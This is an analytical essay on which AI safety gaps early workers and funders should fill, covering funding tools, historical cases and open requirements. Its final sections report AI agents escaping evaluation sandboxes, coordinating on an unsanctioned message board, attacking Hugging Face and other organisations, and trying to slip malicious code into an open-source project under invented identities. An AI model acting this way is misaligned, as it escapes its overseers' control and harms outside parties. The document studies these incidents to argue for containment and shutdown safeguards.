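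Lineage means where the large effort got its founders, staff and ideas. People from the early field often hold important jobs, but their employers might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. In that case, only the difference between the two hires counts. Sometimes no substitute is available, as in Open Philanthropy's long search for a security expert, where a trained person would have made a large difference.

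Motive is whether profit or national security would have produced the effort even if no one worried about AI safety. A strong motive usually means a small *d*. Motive also affects what gets built, since a company protecting its trade secrets will buy only part of the security the public needs.

The table applies these tests to the earlier cases. The last column is a judgement, and someone who knows one of these fields well could reasonably disagree with it.

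| Case | Timing | Lineage | Motive | Probable gain from early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | About 5 years from Open Philanthropy's search to security terms in company policies | METR helped to invent the policies, and RAND's levels influenced them | Strong against criminals, weak against states | Small for basic protection, several years for SL5 designs |
| Compute governance | About 4 years from early proposals to US export controls | Several officials came from CSET | Strong for controls on China, weak for safety rules | A year or two for the controls, more for customer checks |
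| Verification | More than 6 years, with no large government programme yet | A small group whose names recur across projects | Very weak until governments want an agreement | Most of what exists, but useless without a buyer |
| Evaluators | 1–2 years from ARC Evals to the British institute | METR came from a safety non-profit; the British institute later hired a GCHQ official as interim director | Governments want to know about threats, but developers gain little from criticism | Perhaps a year for testing, more for independent access |
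| DNA screening | 2 years from Church's proposal to an industry group, 22 to a US policy with penalties | Companies founded the industry groups; researchers and non-profits built newer tools | Companies wanted sensible rules but had to pay for the checks | Small for the first screening, larger for free software |

The export controls are the best documented of these decisions. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* treats them as part of the technology competition with China, but that competition alone doesn't explain their timing. Two months after the announcement, CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked why the government had acted then, and whether it should have spent longer persuading allies to join. One realistic alternative, then, is that the government would have imposed similar controls a year or two later, after Japan and the Netherlands had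 agreed to join, and these might have worked better.

Individual officials probably affected how far the controls went. According to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Several former officials said Tarun Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the strategy through. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department, later said "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". With different people in the White House, the controls would probably still have happened, but they might have been narrower. This is good evidence that individuals in government mattered, but much weaker evidence that the safety researchers who knew them did.

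### Would institutions have acted anyway?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert gave the general argument for expecting someone else to act. He thinks people who predict disasters underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them: "too often we postulate that people will sleepwalk into a disaster". His examples include predictions of environmental collapse and the Y2K problem, a date error that many people expected to crash computers in 2000.

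Y2K is a favourable example, though. Companies would have suffered from their own failures, and they knew the exact deadline. Neither is true of most unowned steps in AI safety. Somebody also had to notice the error and raise the alarm, so the case doesn't show that disasters get averted without early workers.

Matthew Barnett applied the argument to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). Within a year of ChatGPT's release, while AI was still fairly harmless, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held a summit, Congress had held a hearing, and leading scientists had warned of extinction. Barnett thought the timing showed that impressive language models were the main cause of this response, rather than any push from effective altruists.

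He expected governments to keep responding because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI will improve noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate the risks, and because not being killed by AI is "a natural thing for people to care about". He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He advised people to stop pushing for regulation in general and to work instead on making it well designed and on problems that others would miss, such as the possibility that the values of AI systems will drift over the long term.

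Barnett argued against a view associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that there would be "no fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event after which everyone knows it is time to act. Barnett linked this to Yudkowsky's earlier picture of a small team creating a dangerous system in a basement, with little visible effect on the world beforehand. If AI develops that way, institutions have nothing to react to. So far it has developed in public and at enormous expense, which supports Barnett's view. In the discussion of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, one commenter admitted misjudging how quickly regulation would come.

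But Biden's order, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, lasted only about 15 months before President Trump revoked it. An institution that reacts quickly can also reverse its decisions soon after. Barnett's forecast still has years to run, but a planner shouldn't mark a gap as filled just because a government has started to work on it.

Rohin Shah has also been fairly optimistic. In 2019 he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future). AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* notes that he gave this estimate before taking other researchers' opinions into account. The estimate doesn't cover misuse or seizures of power, so it is little help in judging requirements that concern those. In 2026, Shah told Wiblin that company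 safety teams were "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level".

Companies have a commercial reason to employ such teams. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, the interviewer suggests that developers now need safety work to make their products fit to release. But the teams also drew on university groups. Shah, for example, was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI before he joined Google DeepMind. Without such groups, companies would probably still have hired safety staff, but fewer of the candidates would have spent years thinking about systems more capable than people.

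Verification is the clearest case against relying on institutions to fill a gap. Governments had little reason to buy verification tools while there was no agreement to check. Because the tools take years to develop, even a strong response from mainstream institutions may come late.

Governments also respond more readily to some gaps than to others. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that they have been reluctant to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI, because the federal government is sluggish and officials find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. If this is right, governments are more likely by default to make rules for developers than to improve defences in hospitals or water systems, even if both are equally important.

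Both sides are probably partly right, because early work seems to have influenced what governments did more than when they did it. So many governments acted in 2023 because of ChatGPT's release, which no safety researcher caused. But officials in a hurry use the ideas and people already available, such as the customer checks that Heim and Egan had proposed before Biden's order.

### When starting early does harm

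If early workers influence what institutions do, they can also influence it badly. 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018) warns that the first people in a neglected field disproportionately affect its reputation, who joins later, and early decisions that may be hard to reverse.

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes two examples from the organisation's own history. It once promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and got easy publicity for it. Many people still think this is its top recommendation, despite several corrections. It also announced that it would research how to do good with a career, which led others in effective altruism to put off starting similar projects. Crowding out is worst when whoever claims a task never finishes it, because the people who might have done so have stayed away.

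A field also suffers if its least cautious member can act for everyone. Suppose ten groups independently consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. 80,000 Hours advises people to hold back when most of their field disagrees with them. It also warns that cautious people may take such advice too seriously, and that capable people may leave a gap unfilled while they wait for somebody better.

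Narrow framing is another possible harm. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach defines an existential risk as one that could destroy a very large amount of future value, as judged by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ideas that most people don't share. Whether or not their description is fair, a field that starts with one definition may hire people who accept it and overlook requirements that matter only under another. For instance, a map drawn mainly by people who fear misaligned AI could miss most of what is needed to prevent a coup.

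The first people to work on an issue can also tie it to a single movement. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and said the network was "potentially boxing out other worries". Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, called the influence covert. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the new AI policy groups there had links to effective altruism.

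The fellows are good lineage evidence that early funding put informed people close to decisions. But that funding also lets critics treat a widely shared concern as one movement's project. A scandal in the movement can then hurt people who had nothing to do with it, as happened in 2022 when Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor associated with effective altruism, faced fraud charges. More than a dozen fellows is a small number for a "takeover" of Washington, but suspicion can do damage even if their influence was modest.

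Finally, early safety work can bring forward the danger as well as the remedy. Between 2017 and 2020, safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. Defenders say that companies would have adopted the method anyway once it became profitable, and that having it early let researchers start on harder problems. Critics reply that it made chatbots commercially viable sooner and helped start a race. The time-shift model doesn't settle this, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If *d* was small, both were probably small, and anyone who claims a large benefit with almost no harm has to explain why the earlier start helped safety so much more than business.

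### Questions to ask about a present gap

1. **Who would lose money or power if the gap stayed open?** If a company or government would bear most of the loss and knows it, it will probably act. If the loss would fall on the public, the gap is more likely to last.
2. **How long has the gap been open since somebody pointed it out?** After *n* years in which nobody took it on, a crude formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that somebody will in the next year. After eight years, that is 10%. The formula ignores shocks, so it would have been far too pessimistic about government interest in AI just before ChatGPT.
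3. **What event would bring in large institutions, and how long would they then need?** If they would react to an accident and finish within six months, early work may add little. If they would need five years to build something, it has to start before the accident.
4. **Would they build the right thing?** A government that wants to slow China down may never limit a reckless company at home. In that case it is better to work on the part that the institution has no reason to do.
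5. **What will they lack when they arrive?** Trained people, tested designs and draft laws keep most of their value even if the institution turns out to have different priorities.
6. **Would starting now keep out somebody better?** It is worth asking the likely candidates whether they have plans, and giving a public date after which others should feel free to take over.
7. **What else could the same people do?** Bringing a requirement forward by one year may be worth less than two more years on a problem that nobody else will touch.

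## Getting a gap staffed

A funder can know about a gap, have the money to fill it, and still leave it open for years. Cari Tuna is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy inflection point conversation Cari Tuna*, she says her organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data. She regrets this, because lead harms children's brains irreversibly. (Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its change of name from Open Philanthropy on 18 November 2025.)

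Funders and founders have about seven tools for filling a gap. It usually makes sense to try the cheap ones first, because they show whether the expensive ones are worth paying for.

| Tool | Rough cost | Time it takes | Gaps it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | A few weeks of one person's time | Weeks | Gaps that capable people haven't noticed |
| Research agenda | Several people's time | Months | Problems that split into many separate questions |
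| Small grants | Usually under $150,000 each | Weeks to months | Untested ideas and newcomers |
| Request for proposals | Tens of millions of dollars | Three months or more from application to grant | Research that people outside the field could do |
| Fellowships | Tens of thousands of dollars per person | Months to train someone, years before they can lead | Shortages of trained people |
| Founding grant | $10 million to $160 million in recent cases | Two or three years to build a full team | Lasting work that needs a team and a reputation |
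| Government or industry money | Mostly the time spent winning it | Often a year or more | Work too large for charity, or that needs official authority |

### Saying what the job is

In 2025 Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, listed ten projects he wanted people to work on. For each, he described the project, why it mattered and what the first few months could look like. Describing the first few months is especially useful because it helps people picture themselves filling the gap. The founders of a communications firm specialising in AI safety, for example, would start by talking to potential clients, and at least one of them should already have worked in communications.

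Hazell warned that these were his own opinions, that some people were already doing similar work, and that the ten projects weren't necessarily the most valuable. The right-hand column below is a judgement and could easily omit a small or private team.

| Project | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train security engineers to protect AI systems | Partly filled. The SL5 Task Force recruits engineers, but mainly to design defences. |
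| Research how to enforce and verify AI rules | Mostly filled, by several groups instead of one new organisation |
| Track misbehaviour by AI agents in real use | Partly filled. METR and Redwood investigate incidents when companies let them in. |
| Start a communications firm for AI safety | Unclear, since such firms often work privately |
| Monitor developers' safety practices | Partly filled. Small groups rate developers, and AVERI is preparing for full audits. |
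| Keep expert literature reviews up to date | Partly filled, by occasional reviews of the field |
| Plan how to spend $10 billion on AI safety and resilience | Apparently open |
| Build trustworthy AI fact-checkers | Partly filled. AI assistants check facts, but Hazell wanted open code and published tests for bias. |
| Build AI systems that audit developers | Apparently open, apart from developers' own monitors |
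| Track AI's effects on the economy | Filled. Epoch AI is adding economics programmes, and Anthropic already had a similar project. |

Epoch could take on the last project because it already collected data on AI progress and had staff and a funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a $68 million grant over three years will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity. The communications firm and the AI auditor would need founders with unusual backgrounds, so a published list is less likely to be enough for them.

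A research agenda breaks a large problem into pieces that separate teams can take. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) describes 21 areas of technical safety research, marking favourites with stars and topics that had to clear a higher bar with daggers. Writing even one section of such a document usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That effort is worthwhile if many researchers could use the result, but not if the gap needs just one determined lawyer.

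### Small grants and requests for proposals

A small grant lets someone test an idea before giving up a secure job. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. Its Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. That fund is now closing, and a new Transformative AI Fund is taking over much of its role. The new fund is starting with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants at the old average.

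Small grants are awkward for large funders because even a $25,000 grant takes staff time to assess. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 totaling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each, whereas Coefficient's 226 public grants totaled about $400 million, or roughly $1.8 million each. Most small grants will achieve little, and EA Funds expects a few big successes to justify the rest.

A request for proposals is a better way to bring many researchers into an area at once. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who passed submitted a full proposal, with a decision expected about two months later. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, for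 anything from computing costs to a new organisation.

There doesn't seem to be a public list of the grants made through the request, so its success is hard to judge. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a team working on AI agents, though that grant may not have come through this request. The $40 million would pay for about 97 grants of that size.

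Open Philanthropy called the request for proposals partly an experiment to measure demand. A funder who offers $40 million and gets only $10 million worth of good proposals has learned that the field is short of people or ideas. Offering more money would then do little good.

### Fellowships

MATS pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months. Marius Hobbhahn took part before he founded Apollo Research, though he might have founded it anyway. Open Philanthropy gave $709,567 to extend the programme for up to ten mentors and scholars, or about $71,000 each if all ten took part. Group training can be cheaper per person. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025 for ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that technical safety work requires.

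Fellowships like those run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service can help when an agency has the authority to meet a requirement but lacks the skills, though they won't help much if its leaders don't want the work done. Horizon places people who understand new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. The host gets expertise it might not have been able to pay for, and the fellow learns how government works.

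The grantmakers are also short of staff. Some MATS fellows now work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient, on a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The fellows help investigate grants, assess how neglected possible projects are, and try to interest people in important neglected work.

### Founding an organisation

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, the think tank that later supplied several officials who worked on chip controls. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a lack of good advice to policymakers as "one of the most important gaps we're aware of in this cause".

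The founding team was unusually senior. Jason Matheny had run IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, and his colleagues included a former senior CIA analyst and a former federal judge. Their experience gave officials who might have ignored a group of recent graduates good reason to listen.

Open Philanthropy warned that the advice might come too early to be useful, and that attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, but CSET carried on and Open Philanthropy increased its support that year. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports, and former staff were working at the National Security Council and in Congress. These are CSET's own figures, and they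 measure activity better than influence.

Founding grants have since become larger and faster. Coefficient recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the British AI Security Institute. At the illustrative $500,000 per researcher per year, that would fund 320 researcher-years. Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation.

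Coefficient could move this quickly because a typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the main investigator's. Requiring so few approvals is sensible if transformative AI may be a few years away, but it means fewer people could notice a mistake. Coefficient's current AI work also includes a policy programme in Washington, a team that plans for transformative AI arriving very early, and Project Tailwind, which looks for and funds people who could found new organisations.

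Some founding grants produce results years later, in work nobody planned. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped start Redwood Research. When OpenAI needed outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Redwood already had skills that an organisation founded after the attack would not have developed in time.

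### Government and industry money

Governments can fund work on a larger scale than most charities can, and their involvement can attract researchers who have never heard of AI safety charities. The British institute's Alignment Project began in 2025 with about £15 million from public, corporate and philanthropic partners, and offers research grants of up to £1 million. ARIA, the agency that commissioned the report on FlexHEGs, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees.

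ARIA hires programme directors who each choose a problem and fund work on it. Somebody who wants ARIA to fill a gap should find a director whose problem overlaps with it, or apply to become one. With most other agencies, the first step is to find an official whose duties already cover the gap.

Having a proposal ready to adopt also helps. In 1983, 4.3% of larger American hospitals had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for creating them, and two years later about 60% of hospitals had one. The commission's encouragement may have mattered more than its wording, but the example is still a good argument for Hazell's $10 billion plan, because after a frightening accident a government might want to spend quickly and take whatever detailed plan was available.

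Industry money usually comes with a conflict of interest. Some early conservative law firms in the United States depended on funding from local businessmen, who tended to abandon their free-market principles when government favours would help their own companies. Evaluators who depend on AI developers face similar pressure.

### Evidence from other fields

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines the law firms and hospitals, among other examples. Muehlhauser, who later investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, found that funders of young fields have mostly tried obvious things such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

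Bioethics was once an unowned step. New treatments and research scandals in the 1960s raised hard moral questions, but American doctors' organisations gave them little attention. Theologians and philosophers took them up, supported by perhaps $10–20 million from philanthropists and other funders through the 1970s. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% required one by 1984. These outsiders' ideas shaped laws and textbooks for decades, which annoyed many doctors.

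By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million in geriatrics. It paid to train future trainers, which reduced the shortage of senior staff. It also worked with grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant. A similar approach in AI might add a safety skill to the qualifications auditors need.

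The conservative legal movement improved after its funders admitted they were failing. A 1980 report criticised almost everything they were paying for, and many of them changed strategy. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended seminars run by Henry Manne, an economist and lawyer. The political scientist Steven Teles concluded that change came mostly from new organisations, and that the funders did well by backing a range of projects and learning from the results.

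Cryonics, which preserves dead people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, grew very slowly. So did molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then kept them out. For instance, according to one cryonicist, cryobiologists blocked cryonicists from joining their professional societies. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether this slowed growth much, because the ideas may not work. AI safety researchers still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the machine-learning researchers and security engineers they hope to recruit.

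These cases can't show how often field creation succeeds, because Muehlhauser chose them partly for the good histories available, and people write more histories of successes. He also studied all of them except bioethics fairly quickly. Some fields had help that AI safety can't count on. For example, rich donors and large companies paid to spread free-market economics, which benefited them.

### How staffing goes wrong

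Money can arrive before there are people to use it. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and argues that the field has too few organisations to absorb it. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. One sign of this shortage is that new money mostly enlarges existing organisations while the same rows on the requirement map stay empty. More grants won't help unless some of the money goes into finding founders and reducing their risk.

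A field can also train juniors much faster than it finds people to lead them. As a made-up example, if a programme trains 200 people a year and the field has 20 free supervisors who can each take four, only 80 newcomers will get proper supervision. Signs of this problem are more former fellows moving from one short programme to the next and senior posts staying vacant. Lawrence's *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* lists nine useful projects, including bringing in senior researchers and extending mentoring. Higher salaries may help, and so may grants that let a professor move an existing group into the field.

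Research can pile up with nobody to act on it, which is the imbalance between research and advocacy that Michael Dickens described. Reports that mostly cite each other are a warning sign, as are recommendations addressed to "policymakers" in general. Before paying for a study, a funder can ask who will use it and whether that person has agreed to read it. The American environmental movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, but its leading organisations employed 40 by 1975. AI safety may need a similar change in whom it hires.

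A field may follow its main funder's taste, and this is the hardest problem to see from inside. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 research areas were biased towards what its evaluators knew. It marked new approaches to aligning superintelligence with a dagger, though this topic is close to work Nguyen and Barnett later said almost nobody was doing. A young researcher who needed a salary had good reason to choose a starred topic instead. But the funder also wanted methods that would still work on superhuman systems, and the Resolution grant shows that it will now bet heavily on alignment research. When researchers rewrite their plans to match the latest request but privately think another topic is more important, it is a sign that the field needs more independent funders.

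### One donor's influence on Washington

Critics raised the same concern about concentrated money in 2023, in a dispute over AI fellows in Washington whom Open Philanthropy paid for through Horizon. They feared that a focus on distant catastrophes would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to the network's links with AI developers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tuna's husband, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Licensing rules that kept out smaller competitors might therefore benefit companies close to the donors.

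Defenders reply that host offices choose the fellows and direct their work, and that many scientists with no link to these donors share their concerns. Paying for fellows is also an old practice in Washington, and technology companies do it too. These are reasonable answers to the charge of a takeover, but they don't fully answer the worry about concentration, because a donor can influence a debate just by deciding which kind of expert an office can get for free.

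The CSET grant partly supports both sides. Open Philanthropy published the amount, its reasons and its doubts, so the grant was hardly covert. It also said it feared premature regulation, which doesn't fit the picture of a donor determined to regulate AI. On the other hand, it praised Matheny partly because he broadly shared its approach to doing good, and CSET's first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. CSET had other donors. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, but that is less than 2% of the total CSET announced.

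Coefficient now raises more money from donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. These donors provided more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so roughly 80% came from one couple. New donors would reduce this dependence, but if their wealth comes from AI companies, the conflict of interest could get worse. METR already refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so some of the new money will be unsuitable for the evaluators who most need to be independent. For them, a smaller grant from a donor with no stake in AI may be more valuable than a large one from a developer's shareholder.

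## Applying the method to requirements named since 2024

Lists of neglected work go out of date quickly. According to *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Progressive, nobody had proposed legislation for an AI crisis. By the end of July, two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would let the government order a dangerous AI system shut down. Anyone working from an old list has to check again for owners before calling an item neglected.

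### Lists from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, soon after leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, which named five topics he wanted other people to take on. One was infrastructure for AI agents. He asked what the equivalents of traffic lights and railway tracks would be for software that acts on people's behalf. He thought personhood credentials were essential because they would distinguish people from agents without violating anyone's privacy. He also wanted clear rules on who is liable when an agent causes a major accident. Another topic was the economic "endgame", or what should happen to paid work, education and leisure if AI makes everyone rich enough to retire early. The other three were public awareness of AI progress, the fate of the EU AI Act, and AI literacy.

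In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They list "grand challenges" that would follow, including people using AI to seize power, the treatment of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. Both work at the research organisation Forethought, where the paper sets the agenda for much of the research, so they and their colleagues have probably begun to work on some of these gaps. Two other papers from 2025 each cover one challenge in more depth. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) is about small groups using AI to take power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues) is about people slowly handing over their influence to AI systems.

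Other researchers ask what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called for emergency protocols. Ten months later, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) wrote that very little work had addressed the problem. But he also cites about ten publications on it, which is a lot for such a new topic. Most were from the previous year, and they came from RAND, Apollo Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR, a British think tank) and others, none of whom could switch off an AI system themselves.

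Newer lists add more practical items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes secure infrastructure for evaluations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Lloyd proposed a live database showing how many people work on each AI safety intervention and for how long, after failing to find one. The *Shallow review* already provides part of this by estimating the number of full-time equivalents working on technical agendas, but it isn't live and doesn't cover policy.

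### Claims that events have overtaken

Brundage wrote in 2025 that the biggest bottleneck might be how few people felt the urgency of the situation. That is much less true now. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of those voters were probably worried about local data centres rather than superintelligence. Still, a funder would now do better to pay for good answers to the public's questions than for raising more alarm.

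Brundage also feared that pressure from American companies and the Trump administration would gut the EU AI Act. The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, so its capacity to use them is now the more pressing problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that almost nobody had tried to work out what legal protections digital people should have. People do work on other questions about AI welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper on the ethics of creating willing AI servants, and Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025.

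### Ten requirements in late 2026

In the last column, "unclear" means that somebody is working on the item, but only a proper count would show whether enough people are. Staff numbers and budgets for most of these items are hard to find, so the judgements are rougher than those for security or evaluation.

| Requirement | Flagged by | Who works on it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments that AI agents can't escape, inspected by an outsider | Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Developers; METR after incidents | Nominally owned by developers; outside inspection appears unowned |
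| A public body that can order a dangerous system shut down within hours | CLTR, 2025 | Sponsors of several US bills; California's governor | Unowned in the US and UK until a law passes |
| Tested plans for removing an escaped system and keeping essential services running | Somani and colleagues, 2025; Gruetzemacher, 2026 | RAND, Apollo and CLTR on plans; developers in private exercises | Planning partly staffed; preparation apparently unowned |
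| Credentials, standards and liability rules for AI agents | Brundage, 2025 | Academic researchers; NIST if a bill passes | Unclear |
| A policy for an economy with little paid work | Brundage, 2025 | Epoch and Anthropic track economic effects | Tracking staffed; long-term policy unclear |
| Safeguards against using AI to seize power | Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | Forethought, among others | Unclear |
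| Ways to keep people's influence as AI takes over their work | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Scattered researchers | Unclear, and too broad for one owner |
| Standards for treating AI systems that may have welfare | MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Anthropic, some philosophers | Research partly staffed; standards unclear |
| Limits on claims to resources in space | MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Governments, through the United Nations | Nominally owned |
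| A live count of who works on what | Lloyd, 2026 | Compilers of occasional reviews | Partly staffed |

The first three are the clearest gaps, partly because the events of 2026 tested them.

### Containing AI agents under test

To find out whether a model is good at hacking, testers have to let it hack something. They usually do this in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to the outside world. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that they used a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use in the evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and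 files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Other developers then reviewed their own testing, and Anthropic and Meta found breaches they hadn't known about. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

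The British AI Security Institute had a milder problem in a cyber evaluation of 122 runs, which Eurasia Review describes in an opinion piece, *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, using invented identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. After the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

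Responsibility for containment differed in each case. OpenAI ran an internal test but depended partly on a vendor, which may not have known that its software was containing agents that had been told to look for exploits. Anthropic's problem was the configuration of the tests. The British institute was the evaluator, so it had to supervise models that other organisations had built. METR's investigation of the OpenAI attack concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. This helps explain the attack, but a different kind of investigation would have to establish who approved the sandbox and what they checked.

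The law leaves most of this to developers. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before release. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack, which began inside a structured test of an unreleased model.

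Some people have since taken on parts of the work. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents from inside the company. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. But NIST also has to verify DNA-screening software and may not get the funding for it, and CAISI, its centre for testing AI, is short of money too. If the bill passes, NIST could easily become another nominal owner.

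No outside body seems to be responsible for inspecting a sandbox before a dangerous test begins. Somebody would have to write a standard, and an inspector would need the power to forbid a test that didn't meet it. Someone on duty would need the authority to end the test, and a rule would have to require testers to warn any organisation that an escaped agent could reach. Some SL5 security measures would help, since limits on outgoing data can slow an agent's escape as well as theft.

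Even a good sandbox needs somebody watching it, because a low failure rate still produces failures over many runs. The British institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in twelve. At that rate, 30 independent runs have a 92% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. If better containment reduced the rate to one in a thousand, a developer that did 10,000 runs should still expect about ten runs with unsanctioned actions.

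### Ordering a shutdown

If a system escapes and its developer can't or won't stop it, somebody else needs the authority to order a shutdown. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, but nobody has tested whether it could do so within hours. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 CLTR report, which found that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. CLTR was still examining gaps in the government's arrangements in 2026.

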